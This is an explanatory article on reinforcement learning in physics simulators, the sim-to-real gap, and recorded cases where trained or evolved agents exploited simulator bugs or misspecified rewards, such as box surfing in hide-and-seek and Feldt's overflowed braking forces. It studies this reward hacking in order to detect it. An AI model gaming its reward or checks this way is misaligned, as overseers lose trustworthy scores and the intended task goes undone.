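# Physics-simulator exploits in reinforcement learning and the sim-to-real gap

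## Learning in simulation and the reality gap

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Roboticists run most of these trials in a physics simulator, a program that computes how a virtual robot would move, and then load the learned behaviour onto a real robot. The simulated world never matches the real one exactly, and roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. Because of it, a robot may do worse on a real floor than on the virtual one. It may also learn a physics exploit, behaviour that scores well only because the simulated physics is wrong.

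### The training loop

A few terms recur throughout the subject:

- the state is the position and velocity of every part of the robot and its surroundings at one moment;
- an action is a command that the robot can carry out, such as a target angle for each joint;
- the reward is a number that a program computes after each action, and that training tries to make as large as possible over time;
- the policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. It is usually a neural network.

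A simulator holds the full state, but a real robot's sensors give only a partial and noisy view of it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often base the simulated reward partly on facts, such as exact collisions, that nobody can measure on the real machine.

Training repeats a short loop for millions of steps or more. The policy receives the current sensor readings and returns an action. The simulator computes how that action affects the robot over the next fraction of a second, then returns new readings and a reward. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm changes the policy's network slightly so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

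The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return, a weighted sum of all the rewards in a run:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and E means the average over many runs. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward 100 steps away counts about 5% as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.97, and about 37% as much when γ is 0.99.

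In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) taught two models of humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed. Most of the reward came from matching that speed and the commanded rate of turning. Smaller terms rewarded the robot for staying upright and lifting its feet properly, and penalized it for crossing its feet or issuing jerky commands. A run ended as soon as any part other than the feet touched the ground. The commanded speed changed every ten seconds, and one time in five it was zero, so that the robot also learned to stand still. Such a reward doesn't describe how to walk. The robot learns a gait because walking earns the most reward, so an error in the scoring can produce a quite different movement.

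### Why the training happens in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes days or years of simulated time, or billions of calls to the simulator, according to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023). A real robot choosing an action fifty times a second would need about 230 days of uninterrupted movement to complete one billion steps. It would also fall over constantly early in training, and someone would have to pick it up and repair it.

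A fall in simulation damages no hardware, and one graphics processor can run thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) presents a simulator for surgical robots and robot learning. It reports about 2.03 million simulated steps per second on a single consumer graphics card when running 8,192 copies of a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. At that rate, a billion steps take about eight minutes. On a task that involves pushing a soft body, the rate drops to about 8,900 steps per second, and a billion steps would take about 31 hours.

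Parallel simulation has cut training time for complex controllers from days to minutes, according to *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026). Seo and colleagues trained their walking policies in 15 minutes on one graphics card. This speed matters because engineers rarely succeed on the first attempt. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team trains a policy, runs it on the robot, finds a mismatch with the simulation, corrects the simulator and retrains from scratch.

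Simulation also makes it easier to compare methods, because researchers can repeat a test under identical conditions, which they can't do with a real robot. But more accurate physics takes more computation per step, so a team that needs a billion steps has a strong reason to accept a faster, less accurate simulation.

### What a physics engine computes

A simulator's physics engine computes how bodies move and collide over a series of short time steps, each often a few thousandths of a second or less. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into rigid-body dynamics, collision detection and contact dynamics.

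Rigid-body dynamics is Newton's second law applied to a chain of linked parts. From the masses, the motor torques, gravity and any contact forces, the engine computes an acceleration for every joint. It then moves the clock forward by the time step Δt:

new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

This is an approximation, because acceleration changes continuously while the engine samples it once per step. The rule introduces an error even for a falling ball, whose acceleration is constant. With a time step of a hundredth of a second, the simulated ball drops 54 millimetres in the first tenth of a second, while a real ball in a vacuum drops 49. Halving the time step halves the error but doubles the computation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an early comparison of engines in which too long a step changed the simulated physics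 so much that a robot hand could no longer hold its object.

Collision detection finds which bodies touch, and where. A scene with n shapes has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might collide, so 50 shapes give 1,225 pairs, and checking each in detail at every step would take too long. Engines therefore start with a quick test. According to Genesis World's *Rigid collision*, its engine first draws a box around each shape and discards every pair whose boxes do not overlap. For each remaining pair, a second, exact pass computes the points of contact, the direction in which the surfaces press on each other, and how deeply the shapes overlap.

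Collision detection also involves shortcuts. According to its documentation, MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, replaces an ordinary mesh with its convex hull for collisions, as if the object were tightly wrapped. This fills in the hollow of a bowl unless the user builds the bowl from several convex pieces. The engine also checks for contact only at separate moments. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves four centimetres in a two-millisecond step, so it can be in front of a thin plate at one check and behind it at the next. This is called tunneling in the documentation, and MuJoCo has an optional setting that looks ahead along each body's path to prevent it.

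Contact dynamics then calculates the forces. Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and microscopic bumps that interlock, which no engine can compute at the scale of a robot. Beker and colleagues explain that engines reproduce only the visible effects: bodies do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy. Le Lidec and colleagues state the rules that most engines start from. A contact can push but never pull, and it exerts no force once the surfaces separate. Friction cannot exceed the pressing force multiplied by a friction coefficient, which is high for rubber on concrete and low for ice. When surfaces slide, friction removes as much energy as possible.

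Contact is hard to simulate because whether a foot sticks, slides or lifts off depends on the forces, and the forces depend on what the foot does. All the contacts also influence one another, so the engine has to solve for them together. Exact solutions are slow to compute and sometimes not unique, so engines relax one contact rule or another to get an answer in time. The method behind MuJoCo, for example, applies contact forces to a sliding object while it is still slightly above the floor. With a time step of one millisecond, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a sliding speed of one metre per second, the gap is 0.4 millimetres. Le Lidec and colleagues note that roboticists still disagree over whether this matters in practice.

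### The reality gap and the performance gap

People often use "sim-to-real gap" for two separate things. Aljalbout and colleagues keep them apart. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one in motion, sensing and actuation (the way motors respond to commands). The performance gap belongs to one particular policy: it is the difference between that policy's score in simulation and its score on the robot. Written with the expected return from above, it is

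G(π) = J(π, simulation) − J(π, reality)

Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign, which is more useful here because a positive gap means that the policy performed better in simulation than in reality. A small gap doesn't show that a policy works, since a robot that stands still and fails both in simulation and in reality has a gap of zero.

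The two gaps can differ widely in size. For example, suppose a wheeled cart scores 1 if it stops before the edge of a loading dock and 0 if it goes over. With its wheels locked, a cart moving at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration of gravity. The real floor in this example has a friction coefficient of 0.5.

Suppose first that the simulator sets the friction coefficient to 1.0, double the true value. A policy that moves at half a metre per second and brakes 20 centimetres from the edge slides 1.3 centimetres in simulation and 2.5 centimetres on the real dock. It scores 1 in both, so the performance gap is zero even though the reality gap is large.

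Suppose the simulator is nearly right, with a coefficient of 0.55, and the policy has learned under a tight time limit to arrive at three metres per second and brake 87 centimetres from the edge. In simulation it slides 83 centimetres and stops 4 centimetres short of the edge. On the real dock it slides 92 centimetres and goes over, so a 10% error in the coefficient reduces the score from 1 to 0.

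Le Lidec and colleagues found the same dependence on the task when they ran one walking controller for a four-legged robot under several contact models. The controller planned its steps instead of learning them. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On slippery ground with bumps of about ten centimetres, the speeds soon diverged. Because they compared the simulations only with one another, not with a real robot, they could show how much the choice of contact model can matter but not which model is closest to reality.

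A perfect simulator is therefore neither attainable nor necessary. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a policy can transfer well if it tolerates the differences between simulation and reality. But a small measured reality gap does not guarantee good transfer. They measure the motion part of the gap as an average over the situations that occur in reality, so it can be small even when the simulator is badly wrong in a few rare situations. A policy whose score comes from those situations will have a very large performance gap.

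### Three failures with different causes

When a policy scores well in simulation but fails on the real robot, engineers need to know which of several things went wrong. In a hypothetical case, an arm must learn to lift a cardboard box, and it earns more reward the higher it lifts the box.

A simulated robot arm can exploit the physics engine by pressing a finger into the corner of a cardboard box until the two shapes overlap. The engine then pushes them apart with too much force, which throws the box into the air and earns the arm a high reward. On a real arm, the same motion dents the cardboard and the box stays where it is.

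A misspecified reward reinforces something other than the intended task, even when the simulated physics is accurate. If the engineer defines "height" as the height of the box's highest corner, the arm can earn the reward by tipping the box up on one end and leaving it there. The real arm can do the same and earn the same reward, so the performance gap is zero even though the box hasn't been lifted in either case. Da and colleagues attribute some faulty rewards to the habit of designing them around the available simulator, which neglects real situations and unexpected actions.

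In the last case, the policy performs the task as intended but fails because the simulator was inaccurate. The arm grips the box by its sides and lifts, but the simulated cardboard had too much friction, so the policy learned too gentle a grip and the real box slips. Aljalbout and colleagues list many failures of this kind, including motors that deliver less torque than expected because the battery voltage has dropped, and movements that overshoot because a mass or friction value was wrong.

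Scores alone cannot distinguish an exploit from an honest failure, since both score high in simulation and low on the robot. A better test is to correct the physics and train again. The side grip returns, a little tighter, but the flying box does not, because nothing in the corrected simulation rewards it. Some policies combine the two, such as one that relies on slightly too much friction to lift slightly too fast. A misspecified reward can be fixed only by changing the reward, however much the physics improves.

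When the reward used to teach a skill is wrong, nothing inside the training loop identifies the error, so any correction has to come from outside. One argument in debates on AI risk holds that such errors will show up in the real world, because acting on false beliefs leads to failure.

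## Recognising a physics exploit: the recorded cases

Training cannot flag a physics exploit by itself, so a person has to notice it. In the cases where the discovery was recorded, the usual clue was a result that seemed too good or a video of something no real machine could do. The fix depends on which part of the simulator failed, so a shorter time step eliminates some exploits and has no effect on others.

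### Where the cases come from

Most of the detailed accounts come from one paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for stories through specialist mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Their field, digital evolution, is closely related to reinforcement learning. An evolutionary program scores a population of random designs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats the cycle for many generations. The score, called fitness, has the same role as the reward in reinforcement learning. Evolution can also change the body along with the controller, which allows exploits that a policy for a fixed robot could not reach.

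*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a second collection of about 60 examples, in which a machine met the literal terms of its task without doing what the designer wanted. Anyone can submit a case to the collection, a public spreadsheet called *Specification Gaming Examples*.

These cases are anecdotes, selected because they surprised people. They give no rate of occurrence, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. Other exploits go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers tend to fix the bug and report only the final, successful experiment. Exploits that look normal on video, such as a walk that depends on slightly too much friction, are the least likely to reach either collection.

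### Fast motion and integration error

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, with a small neural network that set the torque at each joint. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, a step-by-step update of the kind described earlier. It worked well for ordinary motion, but its errors accumulated when parts moved quickly. When Sims bred the creatures to swim, some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

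A little arithmetic shows why speed matters so much here. In its plainest form, the Euler method differs from the rule given earlier in one detail: it moves each part at its old velocity, not its new one. Consider a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. In reality, with no friction, the energy of the swing stays constant. The Euler method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

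where Δt is the time step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a step of one millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over a second of simulated time. Drag from the water could easily hide that. A part that swings ten times a second ends the same second with about 50 times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, so these figures don't describe them, but selection for speed would favour the fastest twitch for the same reason.

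After Sims patched the simulator, his creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The usual fix for this fault is a shorter time step or a more accurate integration method.

### Collisions that create energy

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code, which he also had to patch. They knocked two of their own body parts together at the corners, triggering an error that threw them into the air like "impossibly-strong grasshoppers", as Lehman and colleagues put it.

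A simple landing shows how a simulated collision can produce energy. A robot's foot with a mass of 0.1 kg comes down at 1 metre per second. The simulator models the ground as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, so the ground pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre the foot sinks in. The example ignores gravity for simplicity. The foot lands with ½ × 0.1 × 1² = 0.05 joules of kinetic energy. A perfect spring returns all of it, so the foot should leave at 1 metre per second.

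With a time step of 10 milliseconds, the foot can be at the surface at one check and a centimetre deep at the next. At that depth the spring force is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 newtons, which accelerates the foot at 1,000 metres per second squared. The engine applies this force for the whole step, which changes the foot's velocity from 1 metre per second downward to 9 metres per second upward. Its kinetic energy is now ½ × 0.1 × 9² = 4.05 joules, 81 times what it was before the bounce.

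| | Exact answer | 10 ms step | 1 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth when the engine first detects contact | – | 10 mm | 1 mm |
| Greatest depth | 3.2 mm | 10 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Steps with a contact force | – | 1 | 9 |
| Speed on leaving | 1 m/s | 9 m/s | 1.005 m/s |
| Energy on leaving | 0.05 J | 4.05 J | 0.0505 J |

Two errors make the foot rebound too fast in the 10-millisecond case. First, the engine moves the foot at full speed through ground that should slow it, so the foot sinks a centimetre. Compressing the spring that far takes 0.5 joules, ten times the foot's energy, so a real foot would never get that deep. From that depth, a real spring would throw the foot out at about 3.3 metres per second. The rest of the speed comes from the second error, which is that the engine holds the force at 100 newtons for the whole step, although the spring should relax as the foot rises. The engine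 sampled the force only once during a bounce that should take about 10 milliseconds.

The size of the kick depends on timing. If the foot is half a centimetre above the ground at one check, it is half a centimetre below at the next, and it leaves at 4 metres per second instead of 9. A policy that happens to land just after a check gets the larger kick, which sends the foot up about four metres with gravity switched back on. If the reward is for jumping high, training will make that timing more common.

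Nick Cheney and colleagues met this fault while evolving soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator adjusted its time step to each robot, with shorter steps for robots with many cells on the assumption that they were less stable. The body plan therefore affected the accuracy of the physics, and evolution exploited this by producing robots with only a few cells, which got a long step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps without the engine detecting a collision, and the engine then pushed them back up to correct the overlap. These corrections added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor.

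According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney's team ended the exploit by raising the minimum size of a robot, adjusting the time-step calculation to reduce sinking, and increasing the damping on contact with the ground. Damping is a force that opposes motion and removes energy, so it absorbs part of any remaining kick.

A simulated body can also overlap with itself. Krakovna and colleagues show a walker, posted in 2019 by the video maker Code Bullet, that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the motion to "phantom forces" that Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, produced when one leg clipped into the other.

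### Numbers too large for the computer

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good score required low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99,999. The evolved software produced forces so large that the calculation sometimes rolled over. The simulator then recorded a force of zero, which earned a perfect score. On a real deck, the same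 commands would put an enormous load on the cable and the pilot.

Feldt's case is the clearest example of detecting an exploit from the scores alone. He had an estimate of how hard the task was, and the result contradicted it. Lehman and colleagues describe no repair, but they say the episode led to theories about using evolutionary search to find bugs in ordinary software.

A numerical breakdown also ended a well-known run of the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged figure in the MuJoCo engine that earns reward for moving forward quickly. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) used automated search to choose a learning algorithm's settings, which people usually choose by hand. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe what the tuned algorithm learned in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for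 model-based reinforcement learning*. The half-cheetah turned a stumble into a cartwheel and then chained cartwheels together, building up far more speed than it could by running. At 40.42 seconds of simulated time, MuJoCo logged a warning that the simulation was unstable because an acceleration had become huge, infinite or "NaN" (not a number, the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result).

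*Specification Gaming Examples* describes this as an overflow error, but the warning alone doesn't establish the cause. Accelerations also grow without limit when bodies move too fast for the time step, as the twitching swimmers and the bouncing foot show. It is unclear how much of the behaviour was an exploit, since a cartwheel is physically possible and a reward for forward speed allows it. Only speed that came from numerical error would count as an exploit, and rerunning the same policy with a shorter time step would show how much of the speed that was.

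Lambert and colleagues took the broken simulation as a sign that the field had outgrown its standard tests and needed new simulators and tasks. They did not propose a patch. In *OpenAI's o3*, a later essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert attributed such cases to brittle environments and unrealistic tasks.

### Engine rules with no real counterpart

Some exploits need no numerical error. The engine computes exactly what its rules prescribe, and the rules allow something impossible.

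NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players evolve a squad of simulated robots while the game ran. Players placed walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, according to Lehman and colleagues, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up and over the vertical walls. The developers saw it on the screen and traced it to a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine. After they fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

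In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe a longer chain of such discoveries. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. Hiders earned 1 point when no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 when a seeker could see even one, and seekers got the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. Players could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no direct reward for doing so.

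After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. After 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter.

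This "box surfing" worked because the rules let a player move by applying a force to itself, even when it was not touching the ground, and grabbing a box bound the two together. A seeker on top of a box could therefore push itself forward and take the box along. A real person who stands on a box and pulls at it goes nowhere, because the feet push the box backward as hard as the hands pull it forward. The simulated force moved the seeker without pushing back on anything else, and a shorter time step would not have changed that.

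The hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. This stopped some of the surfing but left the faulty rule in place, and teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

Reward would have been a poor way to detect box surfing. Baker and colleagues warn that when two teams train against each other, reward can stay level while both sides improve. Their measure of how far objects moved also rose only slightly when box surfing began.

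Agents found other exploits in the same game. Some hiders took a box as a shield and ran out of the play area. To stop this, the researchers changed the reward, not the physics, subtracting 10 points from any player that strayed outside a square 18 metres across. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists two more exploits that involve ramps. Hiders used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to run a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them upward. In a post on the project, OpenAI, the company where most of the researchers worked, wrote that agents "quite often" find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine. This is the closest any source here comes to giving a frequency, and it is one team's impression of one project.

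Permissive rules also helped navigation agents in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, by letting them slide along walls that would stop a real robot.

### The arm that moved the table

A robot-arm case is harder to classify. In the FetchPush task, a simulated Fetch robot with its gripper locked shut has to push a block across a table to a target position. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an arm that reached the goal by moving the table. It cites a bug report that Chopra filed in 2018 with the maintainers of OpenAI Gym, a collection of training tasks.

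In the current version, documented in Farama Foundation's *Push*, the reward depends only on the distance between the block and the target, and both positions use coordinates fixed to the room. In the default version, a block within five centimetres of the target counts as delivered. A block that rides to the target on a moving table therefore scores the same as one that slides there across a table at rest.

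This case is a physics exploit if the simulated table moved too easily, but a fault in the reward if a real arm could shove a real table in the same way. The documentation offers some evidence for a physics exploit, because the simulated robot's base stays fixed however hard the arm pushes, whereas a real Fetch stands on wheels and might roll backward. An engineer could fix either fault by fastening the table to the floor. Measuring the block's position relative to the table would also remove the incentive to move the table, but another policy could still exploit any error in the table's weight or friction. The task's version history lists corrections to how each run starts, but none to the table.

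### Strange behaviour under correct physics

Odd movement alone does not show that the physics is wrong. When Sims evolved creatures for speed on land, he scored their average velocity over ten simulated seconds, hoping for limbs or a snake-like crawl. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. A real tower also picks up speed when it topples, so the simulator was right and the reward was misspecified. Sims fixed the problem without changing the physics, by giving each creature time to settle at the start of a run before its movement counted.

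A later experiment by Peter Krcah on jumping creatures went wrong twice in this way. Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. Krcah then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures improved the jumping score nearly tenfold. Video showed that they were long poles with a heavy top that kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air. From the scores alone, this would have looked just like an exploit of the physics engine.

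Other surprises are legitimate solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large set of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could pick a new one if a leg was damaged. They looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, including one they assumed was impossible, in which no foot touched it. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The elbows pushed on the ground as feet would, so the gait did not rely on an error in the physics.

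A bug can make a task harder. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen trained a simulated arm to reach points in the air, and after a change to the simulator, training took five times as long as before. When they watched the arm, they found that the change had disabled its main motor. The arm was turning itself by moving its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back. This motion used inertia to compensate for the bug and did not exploit it.

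Krakovna and colleagues class physics exploits and faulty rewards together as specification gaming. In both, they argue, the designer made a false assumption about the task, such as assuming that the simulator had no bugs. This describes the common cause fairly, but the repairs differ, since a settling period would not have stopped Sims's grasshoppers and even a perfect physics engine would not have stopped his towers.

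### Warning signs

The cases suggest several things to check before anyone trusts a high score:

- The score jumps suddenly, or a hard task turns out to be easy. Feldt's near-perfect landings and Krcah's tenfold improvement both looked like this. It helps to write down beforehand how difficult the task ought to be.
- Energy appears from nowhere. A simulator has the masses, speeds and heights of all its bodies, so it can compare their total energy with the work done by the motors. The foot in the landing example gained 4 joules, and no motor supplied them.
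- Bodies sink deeply into each other or into the floor. The foot reached a depth of 10 millimetres, although it had only enough energy for 3.2. Logging the deepest overlap in each run would have exposed Cheney's soft robots.
- Parts twitch or vibrate at high frequency. Sims's swimmers, Cheney's robots and the wall-walkers in NERO all moved by some kind of rapid shaking.
- Success vanishes with a smaller time step. This test needs no further training: run the finished policy again with a half or a tenth of the step, keep the timing of its commands the same, and compare the scores. The foot's launch speed falls from 9 metres per second to about 1.

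Each of these can mislead. A policy may twitch because the reward doesn't penalise jerky commands. A legitimate policy may also fail when the time step changes, if its balance is so delicate that any small disturbance would upset it. The time-step test also misses whole groups of exploits. Feldt's braking force would still become too large for the simulator to store, and a seeker could still ride a box. To find those exploits, an engineer has to check the range of the stored numbers and identify what each force pushes against. The test also doesn't carry over directly to a neural network that stands in for a physics engine. Planners exploit such a network by steering into the situations it predicts worst.

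Lehman and colleagues advise people who train in simulation to watch their solutions regularly. Watching video takes almost no effort, and it exposed the elbow-walker, the pole-vaulters and the disabled motor. It works best on absurd behaviour, though, and a slightly wrong friction value doesn't make behaviour look absurd.

The checks also need repeating after every repair. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. An evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again. It found another high-scoring arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

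## Why optimising harder finds more of a simulator's errors

The search for carbon structures produced a second exploit soon after the physicists removed the first. This was predictable from simple statistics, because a simulated score reflects both how good a behaviour is and how wrong the simulator is about it. Keeping the highest score therefore favours behaviours that the simulator overrates as well as good ones.

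### How selection inflates the best score

Suppose an engineer tries 100 walking gaits in simulation, and each of them would carry the real robot exactly 1.0 metre. The simulator's estimate for each gait has a separate random error, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The errors roughly cancel across all 100 gaits, but the engineer keeps only the gait with the highest score, which is the one the simulator overestimates most.

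Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected size of the largest of n such errors, in standard deviations:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 gaits this comes to 2.50, so the best-looking gait appears to cover about 1.25 metres. With 10,000 gaits it appears to cover about 1.39 metres, and with a million about 1.49. The real distance stays at 1.0 metre. Running the winning gait again in the same simulator doesn't reveal the error, because the same error occurs each time. In another simulator with unrelated errors, the same gait would score 1.0 metre on average.

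Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and it also affects companies that always fund the project with the highest estimated value. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces an analysis in which equal true values are the worst case, because then even perfect estimates could not separate the options. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows how the effect shrinks when the options differ. For three equally good gaits and the same 0.1-metre error, the winner's score is too high by 8.5 centimetres on average. This excess falls to 5.4 centimetres if the true distances are 10 centimetres apart, and to 2.1 centimetres if they are 20 centimetres apart. The original paper gave much smaller figures because of a mistake in its simulation.

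A longer search can still find a better gait, but the overstatement grows too. If the true distances also vary from gait to gait, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the best-looking of 100 gaits appears to cover 1.35 metres and really covers about 1.18. The best-looking of 10,000 appears to cover 1.55 and really covers about 1.27, so the overstatement is about half as large again. Engineers can't tell from the simulated score alone how much of it is error, so they need to test gaits on hardware, as researchers did when they mapped a quadruped's scores in both simulation and reality.

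The effect is smaller when gaits share errors. If the simulator overestimates every gait's score by the same 10 centimetres, the ranking is still right, and choosing the highest score adds no further error. Similar gaits tend to share errors, so 10,000 slight variations on one walk offer far fewer than 10,000 separate chances of finding an error that inflates the score.

Physics exploits can be much worse than a bell curve suggests, because a rare fault can produce a huge error. Suppose one gait in a thousand triggers a collision error that adds five metres to its score. A random sample of 100 gaits has about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of 10,000 is almost certain to include one. Reinforcement learning doesn't sample at random, because once a policy reaches a fault that increases its reward, training makes the actions that led to it more likely.

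### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put this effect into a formula for robot learning. They consider a whole family of simulators that differ in parameters such as masses, friction and delays. Let ξ stand for one set of parameters, drawn at random, and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π in that simulator. Training on n sampled simulators maximises the average

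Ĵₙ(π) = [ J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ) ] / n

The simulation optimisation bias is the expected amount by which the best score found this way exceeds the best score truly attainable across the family:

bias = E[ max Ĵₙ(π) ] − max E[ J(π, ξ) ]

Each "max" runs over all policies, and E averages over random draws of the simulators. An example shows why their order matters. A robot has two gaits, and its floor is equally likely to be grippy or slippery.

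| | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long steps | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Short steps | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

Short steps give the best attainable average, 6.5. Half the time, an engineer who samples a single simulator gets a grippy floor, chooses long steps and sees a score of 10. The other half of the time, the floor is slippery, and the engineer chooses short steps and sees a score of 6. These scores average 8, so the bias is 8 − 6.5 = 1.5.

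The bias can never be negative, and the proof takes three steps:

1. In any sample of simulators, the best score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy, because that policy was one of the candidates.
2. This holds for every sample, so it also holds on average. The expected best score is at least E[Ĵₙ(π)] for any fixed policy π, and that equals E[J(π, ξ)], because averaging over random simulators favours none of them.
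3. It holds for every fixed policy, so it holds for the truly best one. The average of the maxima is therefore at least the maximum of the averages.

The average of the maxima equals the maximum of the average when one policy is best in every simulator. Otherwise the average of the maxima is usually higher, because a different policy can be chosen for each sample.

Sampling more simulators limits that freedom. With three simulators, A, B and C, a policy's average score equals the average of its scores on the pairs AB, AC and BC. Choosing the best policy separately for each pair gives an average score at least as high as any single policy can achieve across all the pairs. Each pair is a random sample of two simulators, so the expected best score with three simulators can't exceed the expected best score with two. The same argument works for any n and n + 1. The best attainable average doesn't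 change with n, so the expected bias can't grow as n increases.

In the two-gait example, the bias falls on average from 1.5 with one simulator to 0.75 with two, 0.625 with three and 0.5 with four. But an engineer who happens to draw a slippery floor first and a grippy one second sees the best score rise from 6 to 6.5. The bias can persist through many samples. Muratore and colleagues imagine a catapult that may stand on Mars or Venus and must throw its passenger as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the bias was still about 0.91 metres.

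The proof is about the average over the family of simulators, so it applies to a robot only if reality behaves like another draw from that family. Muratore and colleagues state this assumption and concede that nobody can guarantee it for a physical robot. A fault that every sampled simulator shares raises both terms of the formula, so it may not appear in the bias at all.

### A stopping rule, tested on two machines

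Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would take the best policy for the entire family. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the amount a policy loses to rivals that trained on other simulators. Their method, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), repeats a cycle:

1. Train a candidate policy on a few randomly drawn simulators, five at first.
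2. Draw new simulators and train 20 reference policies on them, each starting from a copy of the candidate.
3. Run the candidate against each reference in the reference's own simulators, with identical starting positions and sensor noise, and record how far the candidate falls behind.
4. From these differences, calculate an upper limit on the average shortfall, at roughly 95% confidence. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise increase the number of simulators and start again.

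A candidate that depends on quirks of its own simulators should perform clearly worse than reference policies trained in other simulators. However, each cycle of this check needs 21 training runs, and with the settings above only a fifth of the simulated data is used to train the policy that will run on the robot. The check also relies on good reference policies, because a weak one makes the candidate look better than it is.

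Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines with no further training on the hardware. The ball-balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre and keep it there. Each policy had 40 runs of four seconds, five from each of eight starting positions. The cart-pole drives a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 10 runs of eight seconds on it, starting after a separate controller had swung the pole up.

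For comparison, they trained one policy with a standard algorithm on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's parameter values. It solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it failed in all but 2 of the ball-balancer runs and in every cart-pole run. The SPOTA policies succeeded in most cases, but so did those from EPOpt, an earlier method that also varies the simulator and concentrates on the variants where the policy does worst. The results are good evidence for training on varied simulators, but much weaker evidence that the stopping rule improves the policy. The rule mainly provides an estimate of how much the policy might lose in another simulator from the same family.

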